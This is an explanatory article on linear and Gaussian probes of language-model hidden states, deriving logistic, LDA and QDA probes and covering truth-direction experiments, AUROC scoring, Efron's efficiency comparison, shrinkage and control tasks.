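# Linear and Gaussian Probes of Neural Network Representations and the Assumptions They Rely On

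## What are linear and Gaussian probes?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to find out what those activations encode. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence is true using only a language model's activations as the model processes the sentence. If the probe is also accurate on sentences that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. It is harder to determine exactly what that information is and whether the model uses it.

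A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A Gaussian probe fits one Gaussian distribution to the activations of true sentences and another to those of false sentences, then assigns a new sentence to the class whose distribution makes its activations more likely. If the two distributions share the same covariance (their spread and orientation), the boundary between the classes is flat and the Gaussian probe is also a linear probe. This method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). If each distribution has its own covariance, the boundary generally curves, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA).

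### From a sentence to a point in space

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's vector in the light of the tokens before it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the revision as a plain addition,

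$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)},$$

where $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state, and some papers call the same thing the layer's features.

An experiment by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, serves as a running example. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They gave it statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and recorded the hidden state at the closing full stop. This is the only position after all the words, so its hidden state can include information from the whole sentence. Each statement is therefore represented at each layer by a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

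The statements come from a dataset that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple, uncontroversial facts that the models very probably had right. Half of the statements are true and half are false. The probe is trained to predict whether each statement about geography is true, not whether the model believes it.

Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 of the 1,594 statements for fitting and held back 478. At each layer they subtracted the average hidden state $\mu$ of the fitting set and trained a logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

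$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w^\top (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the 4,096 weights in $w$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The network's own parameters stay frozen. The fitted $w$ is also a direction in the space of hidden states, and the literature calls it a "truth direction".

Only accuracy on the 478 held-out statements can show whether the probe has found anything, because it has 4,096 weights and was fitted to only 1,116 examples. When a space has more dimensions than points, some flat boundary will almost always separate the points perfectly, however they are labeled. A researcher could assign "true" and "false" by coin toss and still find a boundary that scores perfectly on the fitting set.

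### Scoring the probe

Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple. Pick one true and one false statement at random; AUROC is the chance that the true one gets the higher score $s$,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h_{\text{true}}) > s(h_{\text{false}})\big).$$

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe ranked the statements in almost exactly the reverse order.

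From layer 4 onward, the probes rank the held-out city statements by truth almost perfectly. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", AUROC fell to about 0, meaning that the probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. This inversion disappears in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had earlier suggested a possible cause. A hidden state may encode something like a close association between the city and the country, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A held-out test guards against memorised labels, but if the held-out statements share a template with the fitting set, it doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or another property that coincides with truth in that template.

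### Means, covariances and Gaussian clouds

A Gaussian probe needs a description of how the points of each class lie. Take the $n_c$ hidden states with label $c$ (say, all the true statements). Their mean is the centre of the cloud,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} h_i,$$

and their covariance matrix records how they vary around it,

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

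The diagonal entries of a class's covariance matrix give the spread of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. The pooled within-class covariance is the average of these matrices over the classes, with larger classes weighted more heavily. With 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a thousand or so statements.

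Covariance supplies a more sensible ruler than ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance from a point to a class mean measures each direction in units of the class's own spread in that direction:

$$D_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}.$$

Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation between them. A point 5 units from the mean along the wide axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 and is well within the cloud. A point 5 units from the mean along the narrow axis has a distance of 5 and almost certainly belongs to another class.

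In a Gaussian distribution the density of points depends on this distance and nothing else,

$$p(h \mid c) \propto |\Sigma_c|^{-1/2}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c(h)^2\big),$$

so the cloud is an ellipsoid, densest at the centre and thinning out symmetrically. Mean and covariance settle its shape completely. They leave no room for a second clump, a lopsided tail or a bend.

The remaining term is the affine map, an invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift:

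$$h \mapsto Ah + b.$$

Such a map can rotate, stretch and slant a cloud of points. It can turn an ellipsoid into a ball, but it cannot straighten a banana-shaped cloud. Mahalanobis distances stay the same if one recomputes the mean and covariance in the new coordinates.

Gaussian probes make up to two assumptions about the hidden states. The first is that the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The second, the shared-covariance assumption, is that every class has the same covariance matrix, so classes differ only in their means. LDA makes both assumptions, while QDA makes only the first. A logistic probe does not model the distribution of hidden states within each class.

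False assumptions do limited harm when a probe is used only to test whether information is present. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018), a guide for neuroscientists, points out that a decoder is scored on independent data, so a bad assumption lowers the score and makes the researcher more likely to miss information than to detect information that isn't there. A classical significance test that assumes normal distributions lacks this protection and can produce false positives when the data are not normal. False assumptions matter more when the researcher interprets the probe's boundary or direction, because these depend partly on the assumptions.

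### Where probes came from

The name and the layer-by-layer method go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took networks that classify photographs and fitted a separate linear classifier to the hidden states of each layer, training it to predict the same categories as the network. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and it rose only once in between, very slightly. They were surprised that the error fell so steadily, because training pushes only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

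They also found that probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8% to 2% in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

Others had similar ideas at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach in language research to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied it to the truthfulness of statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and researchers soon found that such probes failed on negated statements.

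Neuroscientists used this method first. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) dates the idea to brain-scanning studies of the early 2000s. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the typical set-up. A volunteer in a scanner looks at striped patterns tilted one of two ways, and the scanner records activity in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Each viewing becomes a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell the two tilts apart on some of the viewings and test it on the rest. A linear probe works the same way, with hidden-state coordinates in place of voxels, and Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods "essentially equivalent". Artificial networks provide much better data, because researchers can record every activation exactly, while a voxel averages over hundreds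 of thousands of neurons.

Researchers dispute what this method proves. Ritchie and colleagues reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They object that researchers seldom know what the classifier is relying on. For example, the tilt of a visual pattern is easy to decode from the primary visual cortex, whose cells are known to respond to tilt. But these cells sit in columns too fine for the scanner to resolve, so the classifier must be using some coarser by-product, and there are at least three competing theories of what it is.

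### Present, simply arranged, used

Researchers may cite a good probe score as evidence for any of three claims of very different strength: that the hidden states contain information about a property, that this information is arranged in a simple way, or that the network uses it.

Presence means that some function of the hidden state, however complicated, predicts the label. This is a weak claim, because processing cannot add information about the input. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ an early layer and $Z$ a later layer computed from it, then the mutual information $I$ (how much one quantity reveals about another) satisfies

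$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Anything that a probe can decode from a late layer is therefore already present, in some form, in the earlier ones. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person standing near the lion.

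A property is simply arranged when a simple function can recover it, which for a linear probe means a weighted sum. Judging whether the statement about Paris and France is true takes geographical knowledge that a linear classifier can't get from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well wording alone predicts truth on true/false datasets of this kind, and found that it does so at close to chance on most of them. In one transfer test, which trained on city statements and tested on negated Spanish translations, wording reached 0.50, while Marks and Tegmark's linear probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of the Llama-2 model. The most likely explanation is that the model has already looked up the fact and represented the result in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

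Hidden states can also contain information in a form that a linear probe cannot fully read. Saurez and colleagues trained a small network on modular division, which is division in an arithmetic whose numbers wrap around (here, from 96 back to 0), and gave it a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. That output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. A linear probe can also score low because of how the researcher labelled the data. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75%. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player, raised the figure to 99% at one layer.

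The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that its later computation depends on it. A probe's score can't establish this, because the probe is a separate classifier that plays no part in producing the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%.

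To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to alter the hidden state along the probe's direction, or erase the property from it, and see whether the output changes. Belinkov's review describes mixed results from such experiments. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues later removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's hidden states and found that removing an easily decoded property can have little effect on the model's predictions.

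## How do assumptions about class shape produce a linear or a quadratic probe?

A Gaussian probe starts from a description of each class's cloud of hidden states and turns it into a rule for classifying new points. Bayes' rule supplies the link. Suppose that a fraction $\pi_1$ of the statements are true (class 1) and a fraction $\pi_0$ are false (class 0). The probability that a statement with hidden state $h$ is true is then

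$$P(1 \mid h) = \frac{\pi_1\, p(h \mid 1)}{\pi_1\, p(h \mid 1) + \pi_0\, p(h \mid 0)}.$$

Dividing by the matching expression for class 0 removes the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ell(h) = \log\frac{P(1 \mid h)}{P(0 \mid h)} = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \log p(h \mid 1) - \log p(h \mid 0).$$

The quantity $\ell(h)$ is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the two classes are equally likely and 3 when the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of "true". The function $\sigma$ from the logistic probe converts log-odds into a probability, $P(1 \mid h) = \sigma(\ell(h))$. If the densities are correct, no classifier has a lower error rate than the one that assigns $h$ to class 1 whenever $\ell(h) > 0$. The Gaussian probes all use this formula and differ only in the covariance they allow each class to have.

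### One covariance per class gives QDA

Give each class its own mean and its own covariance matrix, and insert the two Gaussian densities. The log-odds become

$$\ell(h) = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_1|}{|\Sigma_0|} + \frac{1}{2}\big(D_0(h)^2 - D_1(h)^2\big).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distances favour whichever class mean is closer. The determinants correct for volume: a cloud that fills more space is thinner everywhere, so at equal distances the tighter class wins. Multiplying out the squares shows how $h$ enters:

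$$\ell(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top(\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1})\,h + (\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 - \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0)^\top h + \text{constant}.$$

The part with $h$ on both sides contains the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair of coordinates, which is why the method is called quadratic. In two dimensions, the boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

The effect appears even with a single coordinate $h$. Suppose two equally common classes both have mean 0, with variance 1 in class 0 and variance 9 in class 1. The log-odds of class 1 are $\tfrac{4}{9}h^2 - \log 3$, which equal zero at about $h = -1.57$ and $h = 1.57$. QDA assigns points between these values to class 0 and points outside them to class 1.

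### A shared covariance gives LDA

Now suppose that $\Sigma_1 = \Sigma_0 = \Sigma$. The determinants cancel, and so does the quadratic part, because $\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1} = 0$. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\ell(h) = w^\top h + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

$$b = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \frac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The boundary $\ell(h) = 0$ is therefore a hyperplane. When the classes are equally common, it passes through the midpoint between the two means. Making one class more common shifts the hyperplane away from that class's mean without tilting it, because the class frequencies appear only in $b$. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so $b$ does not affect it.

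The quadratic terms cancel only if the class covariances are exactly equal. In real networks the covariances differ, so the correct boundary under the Gaussian model is somewhat curved, and LDA approximates it with a plane.

A change of coordinates makes the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ easier to picture. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, rewrites LDA using "spherized" data, $\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean. This map turns each class's ellipsoidal cloud into a ball. If the classes are equally common, LDA assigns each point to the nearest class mean in the new coordinates. Writing this rule in the original coordinates gives the $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the formula for $w$.

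With $K > 2$ classes, LDA computes one linear score per class and picks the highest. Younes shows that this choice depends only on the position of $\tilde h$ within the space spanned by the class means, and that this space has at most $K-1$ dimensions. An LDA probe for ten classes thus reduces 4,096 coordinates to at most nine without changing any of its decisions.

### Diagonal and spherical covariances

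Stronger assumptions about $\Sigma$ produce simpler probes. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and each weight depends on one coordinate only:

$$w_j = \frac{\mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j}}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

If the classes share the same variances and the coordinates are treated as independent within each class, a coordinate gets a large weight when its class means are far apart relative to its variance. This is a form of Gaussian naive Bayes, called "naive" because of the independence assumption. In the usual version, each class has its own variances. The log-odds then include squares of the coordinates but no products of different coordinates, and the boundary is generally curved.

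If the covariance is also the same in every direction, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, then $w = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ changes neither the direction nor the ranking, so this probe is the difference-of-means direction. Researchers use this direction for more than classification. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that shifts a language model's activations from the mean for undesirable answers towards the mean for desirable ones, to make its output more truthful.

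One can compute the difference of means without assuming a spherical covariance, but under the Gaussian model it is the best linear probe only if the mean difference points along one of the axes of the shared ellipsoid. A small example shows what can be lost when it doesn't.

### An example with two correlated coordinates

Take two equally common classes in the plane, with means $\mu_0 = (0,0)$ and $\mu_1 = (2,0)$. In both classes each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8, so

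$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference of means is $(2,0)$, so a probe along it uses only the first coordinate. Naive Bayes gives the same direction here because both variances are 1 and it ignores the correlation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the class means of the score divided by the score's standard deviation within a class. Along this direction, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so the SNR is 2.

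LDA gives

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.6 \\ -4.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate gets a large negative weight, although its mean is 0 in both classes, because it helps predict the noise in the first coordinate. In both classes, when the second coordinate is high, the first is probably high too. The best linear prediction of the first coordinate's noise is 0.8 times the second coordinate. Subtracting this prediction leaves $h_1 - 0.8h_2$, which is the LDA score up to scale. The gap between the class means of this score is still 2, but the variance falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the SNR is $2/0.6 \approx 3.33$.

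The difference-of-means probe assigns the point $(1.5, 1.5)$ to class 1 because its first coordinate is closer to 2 than to 0. LDA, with constant $b \approx -5.6$, gives log-odds of about $-3.9$, or a 2% probability of class 1. The high second coordinate indicates that most of the 1.5 in the first coordinate is shared noise. The second weight would be $+4.4$ with a correlation of $-0.8$ and 0 with no correlation, so its sign and size come entirely from the covariance. A coordinate can therefore have a large weight without differing between the classes.

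### From signal-to-noise ratio to AUROC

If the hidden states in each class are Gaussian, any weighted sum $s = w^\top h$ is Gaussian too. Call its class means $m_1$ and $m_0$, and let its standard deviation be $\tau$ in both classes. The difference between two independent scores, one from each class, is Gaussian with mean $m_1 - m_0$ and variance $\tau^2 + \tau^2 = 2\tau^2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

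$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, the difference of means scores $\Phi(2/\sqrt 2) \approx 0.92$ and LDA scores $\Phi(3.33/\sqrt 2) \approx 0.99$. The gap looks modest because AUROC is squeezed against its ceiling of 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, the error rate is $\Phi(-\text{SNR}/2)$, and it falls from about 16% to under 5%.

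No other linear probe can do better than LDA here. For any direction $w$,

$$\text{SNR}(w) = \frac{w^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

In the spherized coordinates, this ratio is the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference. It is largest when the two directions coincide, which in the original coordinates means $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. The maximum is

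$$\Delta = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0)},$$

the Mahalanobis distance between the class means.

This argument about the best direction uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't require a Gaussian distribution. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the method in 1936 in essentially the same way, by finding the direction in which the variance between classes is largest relative to the variance within them. Lee and Wang point out in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that ordinary least-squares regression on the class labels also gives the LDA direction, up to scale. A researcher who doubts the Gaussian model can therefore still justify the LDA direction as the one with the highest SNR, but relies on the Gaussian assumption when converting SNR into AUROC, reading the score as a probability, or concluding that no curved boundary would do better.

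### How a logistic probe reaches the same form

A logistic probe starts from the equation $\ell(h) = w^\top h + b$. Training fits $w$ and $b$ directly to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log P(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the examples.

To see where this leads with unlimited data, fix a hidden state $h$. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the two classes at $h$ and $q$ the probe's probabilities. The expected loss is

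$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The term that contains only $p$ does not depend on the probe. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe's probabilities equal the true ones. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) uses the same identity for entire classification networks, whose final layer is usually a multi-class version of logistic regression.

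If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the true probabilities are $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ with the LDA values of $w$ and $b$. A logistic probe can represent this function, so with unlimited data it converges to the same weights as LDA, matching both the length and the direction of $w$.

Classes that are not Gaussian can also have linear log-odds. Suppose a measurement $h$ has a lopsided, exponential distribution in each class, with rate $r_1$ in one and $r_0$ in the other. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds are $\log(r_1/r_0) - (r_1 - r_0)h$. This is linear in $h$, so the logistic model is correct even though LDA's assumption of Gaussian classes is false.

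*Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) simulated this case 100 times, with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples in each run. Accuracy was similar across methods, at 69.2% for logistic regression, 68.9% for LDA and 67.7% for QDA. Calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, differed much more, at 2.5%, 5.8% and 12.2% respectively. QDA's added flexibility made calibration worse because QDA still fits a symmetric Gaussian to each lopsided class. A false Gaussian assumption can therefore make the predicted probabilities much less reliable while barely affecting classification accuracy.

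### Efron's comparison

When the Gaussian model holds, LDA and logistic regression approach the same boundary but differ in how many examples they need to get near it. Efron (1975) calculated this difference for large samples. Each method's expected error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate, and this excess shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Efron defined the relative efficiency of logistic regression as the limit of LDA's excess error divided by that of logistic regression. An efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to reach the same error rate.

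Lee and Wang reprint Efron's values for equally common classes. The AUROC column below follows from the formula derived above, and the last column is the reciprocal of the efficiency.

| Distance $\Delta$ between the means | Lowest achievable error | AUROC | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed relative to LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.995 | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0.899 | 1.1 times |
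| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.641 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.343 | 2.9 times |

Efron concluded that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective as LDA. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) restate the theorem in full in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* and note that this relative efficiency also tends to fall as the classes become unequal in size. Lee and Wang put it at 0.51 when $\Delta = 3$, there are many dimensions, and nine tenths of the examples are in one class. Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic-Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant-Analysis*, found that the same ratio applies to hypothesis tests about the weights.

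Logistic regression does worse relative to LDA as the classes become easier to separate because it learns mainly from examples whose class is uncertain. The precision of its weight estimates depends on the second derivative of the log-likelihood, in which each example counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability of class 1. That factor is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. When $\Delta = 4$, the average log-odds in favour of a point's own class are 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997, so most examples contribute very little. LDA gives every point full weight because a point far from the boundary is as informative about its class's mean and covariance as any other.

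Lee and Wang's simulations agree with the theory at moderate sample sizes. They simulated 1,000 five-dimensional data sets at each sample size tested, from 50 to 1,000 examples. The excess errors fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/n$, and LDA had the lowest excess error at every size.

But the comparison is limited for probes, because it assumes that LDA's model is correct and that the number of examples grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Poulis and colleagues fitted their truth probes to 1,116 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and neither method works in its plain form at that ratio.

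### Fewer examples than dimensions

When a hyperplane separates the fitting set perfectly, which almost always happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe has no best weights. The loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-z_i})$, where $z_i$ is the score $w^\top h_i + b$, with its sign reversed for examples of class 0, so that a positive $z_i$ means a correct classification. If every $z_i$ is positive, doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every $z_i$ and lowers every loss. This can be repeated forever, so the weights keep growing until the software stops training.

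The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights, such as $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. As the penalty weakens, the direction of $w$ approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest points. That direction depends on a few examples near the boundary, whereas LDA's depends on means and a covariance computed from all the examples, so the two probes can have clearly different directions on the same data.

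LDA fails for another reason: it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse. The counts below show how many quantities each probe has to estimate for two classes in 4,096 dimensions, excluding the class frequencies. They give a first idea of the difficulty.

| Probe | Covariance assumption | Boundary | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDA | One full matrix per class | Curved | 16,789,504 |
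| LDA | One full matrix, shared | Flat | 8,398,848 |
| Naive Bayes | One diagonal matrix per class | Curved | 16,384 |
| Naive Bayes, shared variances | One diagonal matrix, shared | Flat | 12,288 |
| Spherical Gaussian | One variance for all directions | Flat | 8,193 |
| Logistic | None | Flat | 4,097 |

A full covariance matrix accounts for $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097 / 2 = 8{,}390{,}656$ of these numbers, and each class mean accounts for 4,096. LDA uses them only to compute the fitted probe, which also consists of just 4,097 numbers (4,096 weights and a constant).

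The sample covariance is singular (it has no inverse). It is an average of $n$ matrices of the form $(h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$, each describing variation along a single direction. The deviations sum to zero within each class, which removes one independent direction per class. With 1,116 examples in two classes, the pooled matrix can therefore describe variation in at most 1,114 independent directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining 2,982.

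These zeros come from the size of the sample. Two points in a plane always lie on a line and have no spread at right angles to it, whatever distribution they came from. LDA divides by the variance in each direction, so it would give infinite weight to a direction where the estimated variance is zero and the sample means differ even slightly. Along such a direction, all the true statements in the fitting set share one value and all the false ones share another, so the classes look perfectly separated, but new statements will not line up in the same way. The problem is worse for QDA because it estimates each class's covariance matrix from that class's examples alone, about 558 if the classes are balanced.

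With only slightly more examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix is invertible but still inaccurate. Shen and Dong (2025) warn in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* that it is ill-conditioned in this case. Some of its estimated variances are far too small, so inverting it produces weights that are far too large.

The large-sample theory gives a rough idea of how many examples would be comfortable. For equally common classes in $d$ dimensions, the formula that Lee and Wang take from Efron reduces to

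$$\text{excess error of LDA} \approx \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\varphi(\Delta/2)\,(1 + \Delta^2/4)}{\Delta},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The cost grows with $d$ rather than with the 8.4 million entries of the matrix, because classification needs the covariance only through $w$. At $\Delta = 3$ the excess is about $0.14\,d/n$. Coming within one percentage point of the lowest achievable error in 4,096 dimensions would then take roughly 57,000 examples with LDA and 90,000 with logistic regression. Few probing datasets are that large.

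### Shrinkage

The standard repair for LDA is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ before inverting it:

$$w_\lambda = (\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0).$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards a simple target, here a spherical covariance. Its effect is clearest along the principal axes of the estimated cloud. Let $v_j$ be the unit vector along axis $j$ and $e_j$ the variance along it. Then

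$$w_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{v_j^\top(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0)}{e_j + \lambda}\, v_j.$$

Where $e_j$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the weight hardly changes. Where $e_j$ is zero, the formula divides by $\lambda$ instead of zero, so the weight is finite. Increasing $\lambda$ gradually moves the probe's direction from that of full LDA toward the difference of means, which ignores covariance, because all the denominators are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is very large.

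The two-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Its cloud has variance 1.8 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and 0.2 along $(1,-1)$, and the mean difference has equal components along both. LDA divides by 1.8 and 0.2, so it weights the narrow axis nine times as heavily as the wide one. With $\lambda = 1$, the divisors are 2.8 and 1.2, and the ratio falls to 2.3. The weights become about $(1.2, -0.5)$, the SNR drops from 3.33 to 2.77, and the AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.975. Shrinkage can only hurt in this example because the true covariance is known. When the covariance is estimated, the narrowest axes are the most likely to be artefacts of the sample, so reducing their weight usually helps more than it hurts.

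Shen and Dong describe a common variant, $(1-\gamma)\hat\Sigma + \gamma I$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives the same direction as $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 method sets $\gamma$ from the data to minimise the expected error in the covariance matrix, which is a different goal from classifying well. Shen and Dong instead propose fitting the inverse covariance directly, as a low-rank matrix plus a multiple of the identity. With their default rank of 20, this takes about 82,000 numbers in 4,096 dimensions. They compared their method with ordinary LDA, Ledoit–Wolf LDA, logistic regression and three other classifiers in 20 simulated settings, and their method performed best in 17.

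Shrinkage can also use a non-spherical target. Jiang and colleagues wanted to model the region of desirable answers to each question in Llama3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations, but had fewer than ten sample answers per question. They assumed that all questions share one covariance, citing LDA as the precedent, and mixed the pooled estimate with its own diagonal. More shrinkage of this kind moves a probe towards naive Bayes with shared variances rather than towards the difference of means. Younes gives a version for QDA that replaces each class's covariance with a mixture of that covariance and the pooled one, which covers the range between QDA and LDA.

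Penalised logistic regression behaves much like shrunken LDA. A very strong penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights close to zero, where the likelihood rises fastest along $\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0$, so the probe's direction also approaches the difference of means.

The strength of the penalty or shrinkage, $\lambda$, therefore affects the probe's direction, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They split the fitting set into parts, fit the probe on all but one part, and score it on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and keep the $\lambda$ with the best average score. Younes warns against reporting that average as the probe's performance, because all of the data went into choosing $\lambda$.

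## Why prefer so simple a probe?

A researcher who wants a higher score can replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP computes many weighted sums of the hidden state, sets the negative ones to zero, and then computes further weighted sums of the results. With enough units, it can approximate almost any function, which makes a high score ambiguous. The hidden state may contain the property in an easily readable form, or the MLP may have computed it from other information, much as a powerful decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity.

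### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their main task, part-of-speech tagging, the probe uses a word's hidden state to predict which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, the word has in its sentence. The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

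In the control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary is assigned a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word from its hidden state and memorising its tag. Memorised tags carry over to the test sentences because most of the words there also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

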